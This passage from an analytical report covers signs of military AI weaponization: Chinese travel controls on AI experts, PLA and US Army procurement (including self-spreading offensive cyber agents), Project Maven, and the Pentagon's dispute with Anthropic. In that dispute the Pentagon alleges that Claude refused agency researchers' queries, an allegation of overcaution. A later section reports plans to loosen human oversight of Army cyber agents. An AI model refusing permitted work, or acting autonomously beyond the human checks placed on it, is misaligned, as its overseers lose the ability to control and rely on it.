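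The ministry says the draft is meant to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. That is consistent with concern about AI as a weapon, but a government can have this concern without building an AI weapon itself.

### Why a government might keep its engineers at home

Protecting trade secrets explains most of these controls. That motive fits the questioning of returning travelers, the choice of people by importance, and the screening of DeepSeek's potential investors by officials in Zhejiang. Companies that give away their models' weights still have much to protect. ChinaTalk points out that they keep their training data and training code private, and their staff know how to use both.

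Fear of emigration explains the family rule better than protection of trade secrets does. An executive's child is unlikely to know how to train a model, but a traveler whose family stays in China is more likely to come back. Beijing has some reason to worry about losing specialists to foreign employers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* mentions that Meta has offered AI experts bonuses of $100 million.

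Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, reports a broader version of this explanation from Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who thinks the exit rules show that Beijing is worried about a weak economy and about money and skilled people leaving. By one estimate, about $1 trillion of Chinese wealth left the country in 2025. These worries may help explain Order 841, but restricting a list of people chosen for their strategic importance would do little to stop an outflow of that size.

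Meta's purchase of the startup Manus is another possible cause. Two Chinese founders started Manus in Beijing and moved it to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion in December 2025. China investigated, reportedly barred both founders from leaving the country, and ordered Meta to undo the deal. The deal cannot have started the travel policy, because officials were already warning AI leaders against US trips ten months earlier, but it could have hastened the stricter rules of 2026. Bloomberg wrote that it heightened official fears of losing technology and talent, although its sources said the travel curbs were not necessarily linked to the deal. The October draft would cover such cases by requiring a Chinese company to seek a license before a foreign owner took control of its listed technology.

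A secret state project would also explain the controls, and it is disputed whether China has a project to build AGI. But the reported choice of people fits that explanation poorly. The list includes founders and heads of companies, while a weapons project would have more use for the engineers under them. Their companies also seem to be carrying on as usual. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which would be strange if it were about to lose its best researchers. A government that only wanted to keep the option of a military project open would impose the same controls.

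### Nuclear scientists and state executives

China restricted foreign travel by senior university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned firms for years before it extended the practice to private AI companies. According to The Business Times, the older controls also affected family members. State firms commonly keep their senior executives' passports. In 2023, Reuters reported tighter limits on private travel by civil servants and employees of state-linked enterprises, during a campaign against foreign influence.

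State executives are a more useful comparison than nuclear scientists. Many of them run banks, railways or oil companies, and the state holds their passports whether or not it is developing a new weapon. The restrictions on nuclear scientists are harder to interpret because China has been enlarging its nuclear arsenal, and some of these scientists presumably work on that. In both groups, the restriction comes with the job and stays in force from year to year. If a government restricts a profession for twenty years and starts a new weapons project in two of those years, an observer who treats the restriction as a sign of a new project will be wrong in the other eighteen.

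Suppose, to use invented figures, that a government restricts its top specialists' travel in 95% of cases where it has begun a military project in their field, and in 80% of cases where it considers the field strategic but has not begun a project. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so seeing a travel restriction would raise an analyst's estimate of the chance of a project from 10% to only about 12%.

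A change in the rules is usually better evidence than a standing rule, but the 2026 extension to private firms has an ordinary cause. Much of China's best AI talent emerged after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, mostly at large technology companies and startups. Rules that covered only state employers would have missed these people, so the government had reason to extend the rules even if its aims had not changed.

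### Patterns that would be better evidence

Observers would learn more from researchers at competing companies moving to the same site and staying there than from travel restrictions. Companies have a strong commercial reason to resist such a move, because their staff would reveal their methods to competitors. From 1943, the Manhattan Project brought scientists from many universities to Los Alamos, New Mexico, and housed them there with their families. A restriction on one physicist's travel could have had many causes, but the departure of so many physicists for the same remote town suggested a large shared project.

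Even this pattern can be innocent. In the late 1980s, competing American chip makers sent engineers to Sematech, a joint research center in Austin, Texas. The Pentagon paid for part of it, but the purpose was to improve chip manufacturing. An analyst who finds a similar center in China would need to know whether it publishes research, admits visitors and lets people take what they have learned back to their companies.

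It would also be a useful sign if a group of researchers stopped appearing at conferences and on author lists at the same time, especially if they worked for different firms. Absences from Chinese conferences are more informative than absences from foreign ones, which travel controls alone can explain. A researcher barred from flying to Vancouver can still give a talk in Shanghai, unless the work has become secret.

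New security clearance requirements for whole teams would be better evidence of a secret project than travel approvals for famous individuals. Bloomberg's sources describe a travel-control list based on a person's importance, but a secret project has to vet everyone with access, including the technicians who replace failed chips and the clerks who order them. Routine defense contracts can require clearances too, so the clearances would show that a team is doing secret work, but not the scale or aim of that work.

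A family that needs permission to visit Singapore can still keep its home, schools and jobs, but it would give up most of these by moving to a remote site. Few families would do that for a project that lasted only a few months. Companies also relocate staff when they open a new campus, but they normally advertise the place to recruits. Neither of Bloomberg's reports describes shared sites, team clearances or relocated families.

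### What each pattern costs, and how a state could fake or avoid it

Travel approvals are a small burden on a government, and employers bear most of the damage. According to ThePrint, the curbs could make it harder for Chinese AI firms to recruit and keep people. Tom's Hardware adds that Chinese specialists abroad may decide not to return, while engineers at home may leave before officials list them. For example, if a laboratory hired 40 senior researchers a year, 10 of them from abroad, and the controls deterred half of those 10, it would lose one hire in eight. The economist Alicia Garcia-Herrero, quoted by Prior, expects limits on skilled workers to do more economic damage than limits on money.

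Bringing researchers together disrupts their work much more than restricting their travel. If a state took 200 researchers from five companies and each lost three months to the move, it would lose 50 person-years of work before the project properly began. The companies would also lose staff they need. Giving up 40 people would have taken nearly a third of DeepSeek's staff in early 2025. Several competitors would probably then delay new models at about the same time, which outsiders could see from the release dates.

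| Pattern | Main cost | How to fake it | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel approvals for individuals | Lost recruits and foreign contacts | Leak word of a list to reporters | Ask people privately not to travel |
| Rival firms' researchers at one site | Months of work, and delays at the firms they leave | Open a national laboratory whose staff stay at their companies | Connect separate offices to a shared data center |
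| A group vanishing from conferences and author lists | Lost credit and less outside criticism | Tell a few well-known people to stay away for a season | Let them go on giving talks about older work |
| Clearances for whole teams | Delayed starts and fewer eligible recruits | Announce vetting and do little of it | Use staff who already hold clearances |
| Relocated families | Refusals, and partners who give up jobs | Build housing and leave it empty | Choose a site in a city where the staff already live |

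The cost of moving the families would not deter a state. Housing and schooling for 200 households at $50,000 each would come to $10 million a year, far less than the cost of a large data center. Refusals would be a bigger problem. If one researcher in five declined to go, the project would have to replace 40 people from a small pool, and the 40 who refused would know they had been asked to move.

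A bluffing government would find travel controls the easiest sign to fake, because a few conversations with reporters could create the impression that a list exists. A real list can also serve as a message. Dylan Loh, another academic in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that Order 841 signals that China will act against leaks. That message influences engineers at home even if officials never ban anyone. Faking a concentration of researchers for a year would be harder, because their companies would lose nearly as much useful work as they would to a real project.

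An AI project is easier to hide than the atomic bomb project was, because AI researchers can use a distant data center from their usual desks, while the bomb's physicists had to work near their reactors and explosives. A state worried about leaks might still prefer to put its researchers in one guarded building, but the lack of such a site is not strong evidence that no project exists. The state could also hire new graduates, whose absence from conferences nobody would notice.

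The travel list could help hide a secret project. When only a few researchers needed permission to travel, a refusal would have drawn attention to their work. As officials add more of the country's leading AI specialists to the list, a refusal to someone on a secret project will be harder to distinguish from the others.

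## Procurement: Chinese military tenders and the US Army's search for cyber agents

A travel list shows which specialists a government values, but not what it wants them to build. Purchasing records can show that, because a military has to tell suppliers what it needs. But armies often don't buy what they ask for or use what they buy. The threshold here is a commitment to weaponize, or a commitment to deploy if the tool is purely defensive.

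### From market inquiry to multi-year support

A military purchase often begins with a market inquiry, in which officials publish questions or hold a meeting to learn what companies could supply. They then invite short proposals, called white papers, and ask the most promising companies to present. One or more of those companies build a prototype. If it works, the military may sign a production contract and later pay for several years of updates, repairs and training.

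| Stage | What the buyer has put in | What it loses by cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Market inquiry | Some staff time | Almost nothing |
| White papers and presentations | A few weeks of reviewers' time | Almost nothing, though the bidders lose their work |
| Prototype | Often a few million dollars or less | The money spent so far and some months |
| Production contract | An order for set quantities | Payment for work done and the supplier's costs of stopping |
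| Multi-year support | Yearly payments, trained operators, changes to other systems | All of that, plus a tool its units have come to rely on |

The US government can end nearly any contract "for convenience". It then owes the supplier for finished work and the reasonable costs of closing out the contract, but not for profit on work not done. The government can therefore back out of even a production contract, and units that have reorganized around the product bear the greater loss.

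An Army competition for robotic supply vehicles gives some idea of how many prototypes are never bought. Soldiers in Hawaii tested equipment from six companies in November 2026. MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* reports that the Army could then award as many as six prototype agreements, worth at most $2 million each, and buy from one to three of the companies after a further assessment. If all six get an agreement, at least half of the prototypes will lead to no purchase even if the program goes to plan, so a prototype agreement alone doesn't show that the Army has decided to field the vehicle.

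The stages can also pass quickly. In April 2026 the Army invited proposals for electronic warfare equipment, and by 11 September it had awarded two production contracts for sensors, worth nearly $196 million in total (Lawrence 2026, *Army awards $196M for sensors in first production contracts*). An observer who checks the records twice a year might see only the final stage.

### What CSET counted in Chinese military notices

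The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, publishes many of its unclassified tenders and contract awards online. Georgetown's CSET has used these notices in three studies.

In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy reviewed more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies had published between April and November 2020. They identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, about one record in 200, and sorted them into uses that included autonomous vehicles, intelligence and surveillance, predictive maintenance, electronic warfare, simulation, command and control, and target recognition. Most of the 273 suppliers were private technology companies rather than state-owned arms makers, and only 8% appeared on US export-control or sanctions lists. The team estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a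 year on AI, but they extrapolated this figure rather than adding up published prices.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, covers 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024, focusing on the winners. Of the 338 organizations with at least two awards, nearly three-quarters were "nontraditional vendors," the study's term for firms that report no state ownership, although state-owned defense groups were among the leading winners.

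The first count comes to about 43 contracts a month and the second to 119, but part of the increase may come from the method, because the teams drew on different collections of notices and did not count the same things. According to both studies, the PLA buys much of its AI from ordinary companies. A contract with a young private firm is therefore normal, and is little evidence that a project is unusual or urgent.

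CSET's third study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), examines thousands of requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which precede contract awards. PLA units wanted software to help commanders make decisions, combine data from many sensors, and control unmanned vehicles, among many other things. These requests are good evidence of what Chinese officers think AI could do for them, but weaker evidence of what the PLA can do, because buyers usually ask for things they don't yet have.

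### Tenders that name DeepSeek

Most of these notices concern narrow software, such as a program that recognizes ships. Frontier models appeared in the records later. In October 2025, Reuters reported that its review of research papers, patents and procurement records had found a dozen tenders from PLA bodies that year referring to DeepSeek and one referring to Alibaba's Qwen models. A dozen is very few compared with the 119 AI awards a month in CSET's count. The true number of tenders for general-purpose models is probably higher, since a unit can ask for "a large model" without naming one.

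DeepSeek gives away its models' weights, so the PLA doesn't need to buy the model named in such a tender, and DeepSeek may not even know about the project. The unit is paying some other company for servers, for adapting the model to the unit's documents and for connecting it to the unit's systems. In Hickey's terms this is conversion work, so the contract could be informative if the notice described the work in detail. An analyst can learn little from the model's name except which free model was popular that year.

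How a military uses a model also matters more than which model it uses. In early 2025, a general hospital of the PLA's Central Theater Command said it had approved a DeepSeek model, running on local servers, to suggest treatments to its doctors. If the hospital did what it said, the Chinese military has deployed the model, but for a purpose unrelated to weapons. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that could drive itself on support missions, reportedly with DeepSeek's help. This sounds far more like weaponization, but Norinco was presenting a product it wanted to sell, and it needed only one working vehicle to do that.

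Reuters could not establish that the PLA had put all the systems it found into service, and public notices seldom contain enough information to do so. A notice may give a unit's code number instead of its name, leave out the price or quantity, and show the technical requirements only to bidders with a security clearance. Some tenders fail because too few companies bid. Even after an award, the supplier has to deliver the product, the unit has to test and accept it, and soldiers have to start using it. The PLA has little reason to announce those later steps, so a foreign reader may see many tenders but little evidence of whether the products were delivered or used.

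### ECHOTRIBBLE

The United States publishes more about its purchases, and a leak in October 2026 let readers compare one public record with what the Army was telling bidders. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, The Intercept, 2026) describes documents from ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army Cyber Command program. The Army wants AI agents that can move through an adversary's computer systems on their own and "neutralize" targets there, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently. The documents also describe agents that copy themselves to other devices on a network and then erase themselves, according to *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Help Net Security, 2026).

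Much of this history was already public on the website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defense nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia, that runs the effort with the command's technology center. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) pieces it together. On 24 June the two centers held a meeting for 43 people from 29 organizations, including Amazon Web Services, a university and an Air Force cyber squadron. On 16 July the Army posted a request for white papers and received 65. Five companies presented their ideas online from 6 to 8 October, and on the last day the assessors chose one, which the Innovation Center has not named. A statement of work and a contract were still to follow.

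In leaked answers to bidders' questions, the Army said the program was "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The public notice omitted this, the most important fact about the purchase. The program's official title is Agentic C2 Framework Tool, and the public summary uses the phrase "threats/targets", which could describe a tool for cleaning intruders out of the Army's own networks. The buyer's identity did not settle the matter either, since Army Cyber Command both defends and attacks. A careful reader might have guessed the purpose from the public slides, which included an example of the software spreading from a laptop to an iPad and two desktop computers.

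The Army's intention to have such a weapon is thus well documented, but nothing in the public record shows more commitment than an experiment would require. By 20 October the Army had held two events and used some reviewers' time, and it could have dropped the idea with almost no loss. The center also holds such events routinely. Intelligence Community News lists another with the same command in April 2026, on "AI Effects at the Edge".

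There is also no evidence of a finished tool, and Help Net Security notes that nobody outside knows whether the program has produced one that works. In the June slides, the prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. If those six months run from the choice of a company, the prototype will not be ready until April 2027 at the earliest. The November date would hold only if work had begun in May, before the first meeting with industry, or if the winner already had most of the software. Army Cyber Command also did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage. It would need rules on that before using such agents, because experts warned that the agents might pass through the networks of a water utility or a small business on the way to their target. The command may have such rules, but it has not made any public.

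### Project Griffin

In the same months, the Army was buying agents to defend its networks. Its principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, told a conference of AFCEA, a military communications association, that Project Griffin grew out of an exercise in the spring of 2026. The Army had brought 14 companies to the Pentagon and asked how it should respond to thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reported that the exercise was about securing networks. The Army wants agents that read data from its network sensors and act against intruders faster than a person could.

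The request for proposals came out in late August, stayed open for a week and drew 108 submissions. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* says the Army narrowed the field to ten companies and then to two. Pugh expected to announce both awards on Friday, 16 October, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*.

By 28 October the Army had named Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology services company, for a pilot. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) gives its total value as $2.6 million. An executive at World Wide Technology called the work a prototype. Griffin is therefore one stage further along than the public record shows ECHOTRIBBLE to be, but it is still an experiment, and the Army would lose at most $2.6 million and a few months by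 ending it.

Some details suggest that the Army's pilot is more than an experiment. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* reports that a newly created project manager for cyber warfare will run it, which places it in the part of the Army that buys equipment in quantity. The Army has also said that a unit called Task Force Secure will operate the tool, starting on the Army's own part of the Pentagon's network. It also asked bidders to keep running costs down, as the headline of *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) suggests. (Developers charge for AI by the token, a short piece of text.) A buyer that wanted only a demonstration would have less reason to worry about those costs. However, the head of Army Cyber Command said that the Army had not yet decided which actions agents may take without a person.

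Griffin would look further ahead even if both programs moved at the same speed, because officials like to talk about defensive projects. The Army named both of Griffin's winners but has not named ECHOTRIBBLE's. Griffin's apparent lead therefore doesn't show that the Army is more serious about defense than attack. Nor do the proposal totals of 65 and 108, which reflect how many companies want to sell agents to the Army, and a short paper takes little effort to write. One company can also be interested in both kinds of work. Amazon Web Services, for example, attended the ECHOTRIBBLE meeting in June and won a Griffin award in October.

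### Which purchases discriminate best

For most weapons, the quantity ordered is a good guide to whether a military plans to use them or only test them, because an army needs a few missiles for testing but hundreds for fighting. Quantity is a poor guide for software, because an extra copy costs almost nothing and a license for 100,000 users may be a supplier's introductory offer. For a frontier model, the nearest equivalent to order size is the computing capacity that the military reserves to run it, especially on classified networks, where civilian customers cannot use the same machines.

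A permanent training course with its own instructors is better evidence of deployment than a large exercise, since an army has no need to teach next year's recruits a tool it plans to drop. Training also takes soldiers' time, which commanders guard. If 500 soldiers each spend two weeks on a course, the force gives up 1,000 weeks of work, or about 20 person-years. But experiments can involve large numbers of people too. In July 2026, the US Army had 10,000 participants at Fort Irwin, California, testing software for its new battlefield command system, Next Generation Command and Control.

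The Army has moved from experimenting with that command system to buying it. Military Times' *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (2026) reports that the Army has given the software to soldiers in two infantry divisions and is delivering it to I Corps, which commands troops in the Indo-Pacific. It is paying nine companies $93.6 million over one year for applications. The defense company Anduril also has a $162.8 million contract to refine the underlying software, which could grow to $1.8 billion. The initial contract is only about 9% of that maximum, so the maximum is weaker evidence of a real commitment than the named divisions are. The system is not a frontier model, but a commitment to deploy one should involve similar contracts and deliveries to named units.

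Maintenance distinguishes commitments from experiments better than training does. A prototype only has to work until it is assessed, while a tool in regular use needs repairs, new versions and on-call support. This is especially true of cyber weapons, which stop working when defenders fix the flaws they rely on. A military that wants such a weapon ready at any time has to keep paying for it, so a contract for several years of updates is an installment cost in the sense used earlier. Becoming a program of record, with an approved requirement and its own budget line, is a similar step. Pentagon leaders have sought that status for the targeting system Project Maven.

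Even a support contract may not show whether a tool is a weapon, since armies also buy support for payroll software. Integration with a named weapon or network does show this, but only if the tool is connected to the live system, because engineers routinely link prototypes to a copy of a network for testing. The best single sign of a real move to deploy or weaponize AI is therefore a contract to support a tool for several years on a named operational system.

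Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of committed programs and 5% of experiments sign a support contract within two years. The likelihood ratio for a support contract is then 14. If 90% of committed programs and 60% of experiments award a prototype contract, the ratio for that award is only 1.5. Training and spare parts add no further evidence if the same support contract covers them, because one decision produced all three. The analyst has to wait for the stronger evidence, since support contracts come after the military has decided to adopt the tool, and sometimes after the tool is in use.

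### Decoys, classified budgets and civilian fronts

A ministry that wants to seem advanced can publish a decoy tender for autonomous hacking agents in an afternoon. Most of the work falls on the companies that answer. If two people had worked for a week on each of ECHOTRIBBLE's 65 white papers, the bidders would have spent 130 person-weeks, or about two and a half person-years. If a buyer repeatedly wasted bidders' time this way, fewer companies would answer its real requests. Faking an award is harder because a company has to cooperate, and faking five years of support would cost nearly as much as providing it. Outsiders can't distinguish a decoy from the many honest tenders that lead nowhere, but an analyst who already gives little weight to early notices would not be misled much by one.

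Concealment is the bigger problem. A bland official title was enough to hide ECHOTRIBBLE's purpose, and a classified budget can hide a whole program. The US Air Force's F-117 stealth aircraft entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until November 1988. During those five years, the lack of a public production contract was no evidence that the aircraft did not exist. If ECHOTRIBBLE disappears from the public record after its prototype, outsiders will not be able to tell from its absence whether the Army cancelled it or classified it. A military can also build its own tools, as Army Cyber Command is doing by training its own agents, which requires no tender for the finished product.

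China has also used a civilian front to buy an aircraft carrier. In 1998 a company from Macau bought the unfinished Soviet carrier *Varyag* from Ukraine for $20 million, saying it would turn the ship into a floating casino. The hull reached a shipyard in Dalian in 2002, and ten years later the Chinese navy commissioned it as the *Liaoning*. The sale documents would have misled anyone who relied on them, but the refit revealed the ship's military purpose because shipyard workers had to install engines, radar and a flight deck where satellites and people in the harbor could see them.

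An army can hide that it is acquiring AI by renting a model through a reseller or a university, or by downloading open weights, which leaves no sale to trace. But a supplier that doesn't know its customer is a military one cannot adapt the product to military networks or repair it there. The army then needs its own engineers or a cleared contractor for that work, and the job advertisements and smaller contracts for them may be the only part of the acquisition that outsiders can see.

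## Integration into military systems: from Project Maven to cyber agents

After acquiring an AI tool, an army still has to connect the tool to its networks, train people to use it and decide what it may do without a person's approval. Outsiders can follow much of this in the Pentagon's Project Maven, which began as a trial in 2017 and by 2026 was helping US forces choose targets in a war with Iran. The threshold here is a commitment to weaponize, which is met when commanders act against an adversary based on the system's output.

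### From drone video to targeting

The Pentagon launched Maven to spare analysts from watching surveillance video for up to 16 hours a day. Its software detected and tracked objects in footage from drones, aircraft and satellites. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that around 2022 officials split most of the program between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes imagery, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The current version, the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines video, satellite images, intelligence reports and other data on shared maps. Within this one program, an operator can mark a detection as a target, compare the weapons or aircraft available to attack it, and send the chosen plan on for action.

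In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir, worth up to $480 million, for the Maven Smart System. The contract at first covered five of the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. By March 2026 every combatant command was using the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

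Having an account doesn't mean using it regularly. About 5,500 Marines used Maven in one month of summer 2026, or roughly 3% of the active Marine Corps, based on the figure in Terrill (2026), *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The Corps' license then covered only certain units, on a single secret network. From 1 October it covered the whole Corps, including reserves. It also extended from unclassified to top secret networks, according to a source in Vincent (2026), *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

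Defense officials say US forces used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Both figures come from officials promoting the system, and neither shows how many of the targets analysts would have found without it. The figures are still good evidence that commanders acted on Maven's output.

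### When an outsider could have known

By the end of May 2024, an outside observer could have concluded from Maven's combat use and its new contract that it was no longer an experiment. That February, the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had said publicly that its staff used Maven's software to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Combat use alone could have been a trial, since Maven's first algorithms had gone to the Middle East within a year of the project's launch. But the May contract had a five-year term and named the commands that would use the system.

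| Date | Public evidence | What it supported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Launch of an image-analysis project | An experiment |
| February 2024 | An official describes its use in air strikes | Operational use by at least one command |
| May 2024 | Five-year contract, ceiling of $480 million, five commands | A commitment to weaponize |
| May 2025 | Ceiling raised to nearly $1.3 billion | Expected growth in use |
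| March 2026 | Use in every combatant command, and an order to make it a program of record | A lasting place in the budget, if officials carried out the order |
| October 2026 | Licenses for the whole Marine Corps | Routine use well beyond targeting staffs |

Palantir stated in 2024 that Maven had become a program of record when it moved to NGA in 2023. This gives some support for an earlier date, but the 2023 change covered only NGA's part of the program. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the Pentagon would not explain how this differed from the 2023 change. Eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the step as an order, and the Pentagon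 does not appear to have announced its completion since.

An analyst who waited for program-of-record status would thus have missed the commitment for nearly two years, even while US forces used the system in a war. Emelia Probasco of CSET argues that Maven did not need the status and grew quickly because it had so little formal structure. She sees the designation mainly as a signal to the armed services to start organizing training and maintenance. Its absence is therefore weak evidence that a military is still experimenting with a piece of software.

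### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon opened in December 2025, gives more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. Google's Gemini came first, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon has cleared all three for sensitive but unclassified data. It expects people to use ChatGPT mainly for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave travel forms as an example.

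The site is open to about 30 times as many people as use Maven. It shows a commitment to deploy AI, but it is much weaker evidence of weaponization than Maven is. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before its approval, which an army would not normally do for a demonstration. But a defense ministry with no plan to use AI against anyone would still want its staff to finish their paperwork faster. The announcing official's statement that the new models would help "warfighters" adds little evidence of weaponization, because the Pentagon describes nearly everything it buys that way.

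Two developments around GenAI.mil are more informative than its number of users. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that his team works inside units and builds tools for them with both GenAI.mil and Maven. One of these tools, an agent developed with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reports. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had also agreed to use models and services from eight technology companies on its classified networks. Those agreements matter more for detecting weaponization, because the military keeps its targeting data on those networks.

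### What it cost to remove Claude

Anthropic was not one of the eight companies, although it said in 2024 that it was the first AI developer to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. That year the military began using its Claude models in connection with operations, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that Claude was also part of Maven, which US forces were using widely against Iran.

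By then the Pentagon had ordered Claude's removal. Anthropic's contracts did not let the military use Claude to monitor Americans en masse or to wage lethal warfare autonomously. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog summary of the later court opinion, gives most of these dates.

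Anthropic argues that current frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It also argues that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon replies that it cannot depend on a supplier that decides which lawful operations to support. It feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon gave the court evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation. AFPI, a policy institute that supported the government in court, argues that a company embedded in military systems should not be able to veto lawful operations. Seventeen former national security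 officials supporting Anthropic told the court that Hegseth had announced his decision first and justified it afterwards (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

The courts have reached different results because Hegseth made the two designations under different laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, holding that the law does not require the supplier to have hostile intentions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) warns that contractors who use Claude in government work still face legal risk under that ruling. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18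 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

The timetable gives some idea of how hard it is to remove Claude. The 180 days ran until 2 September, and the military kept using the model in the Iran war in the meantime, even though Hegseth had declared it a risk to national security. Anyone replacing a model inside a system like Maven has to connect the new one to the same data, test it and retrain the people who had learned to work with the old one. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said his department was not using Claude for "war activities", which left open whether it still used the model for anything else. Freedom Bunker's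 *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan website's account of his television interview, quotes the remark.

When a model takes a long time to remove, that shows people had come to rely on it, unlike a trial that an officer could end in an afternoon. It doesn't show that they used it for weapons, since an accounting system can take just as long to replace. How hard a model is to remove also depends on the design of the surrounding software. The Pentagon says it wants an architecture that lets it change suppliers easily. If it succeeds, any one model will become easier to remove even as the military comes to depend more on AI.

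The military was bringing in eight other suppliers in the spring of 2026, so someone who tracked only Claude would have mistakenly recorded a retreat from frontier AI. The military had committed itself to having frontier models, and could change which ones it used. Its willingness to lose a working model in wartime does not prove that it planned an autonomous weapon. It may have objected on principle to a supplier's conditions or, as the San Francisco judge concluded, wanted to make an example of Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal was also a costly signal, though a surge in public use of Claude after the ban probably recovered some of the cost.

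### Task Force Lexington

Maven and Claude mostly gave people information to act on. Army Cyber Command is also building agents that act on networks themselves. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people. The group took roughly 45 days to create and train agents that copied human workflows. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, revealed the group in August.

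Each agent has a job, such as data engineer or host analyst, and a qualification record like a soldier's. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* reports that a person watches the agent on a mission, and the agent gets more training when it makes a mistake. According to The Vanguard USA, the agents began in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and their supervisors later let them work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. By August, the command had 17 "agentic mission elements", and its agents were searching the network for threats every day.

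Eubank said the command had purposely avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their running costs. Lexington is therefore useful for studying how an army hands work over to software, but it isn't evidence that the Army has weaponized a frontier model.

On 12 October, Eubank said all of the agents' work had a "human in the loop". *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised. Eubank expects the limits to loosen and asked how the command could "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". The agents' roles include attacking networks, but Eubank has described their defensive work in more detail.

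"In the loop" normally means that a person approves an action before it happens. Some of Eubank's remarks suggest a looser arrangement. In August he described people as "in and on the loop". A person "on the loop" only watches and steps in if something goes wrong. In October he said that every team of agents checks in with its human team daily, and that an agent had done in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that rate, a daily check would cover about three months of human work, and a reviewer would probably look at only a sample of it. He was describing a single task, though, and other tasks may go more slowly.

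### Is delegated authority a better sign than installed software?

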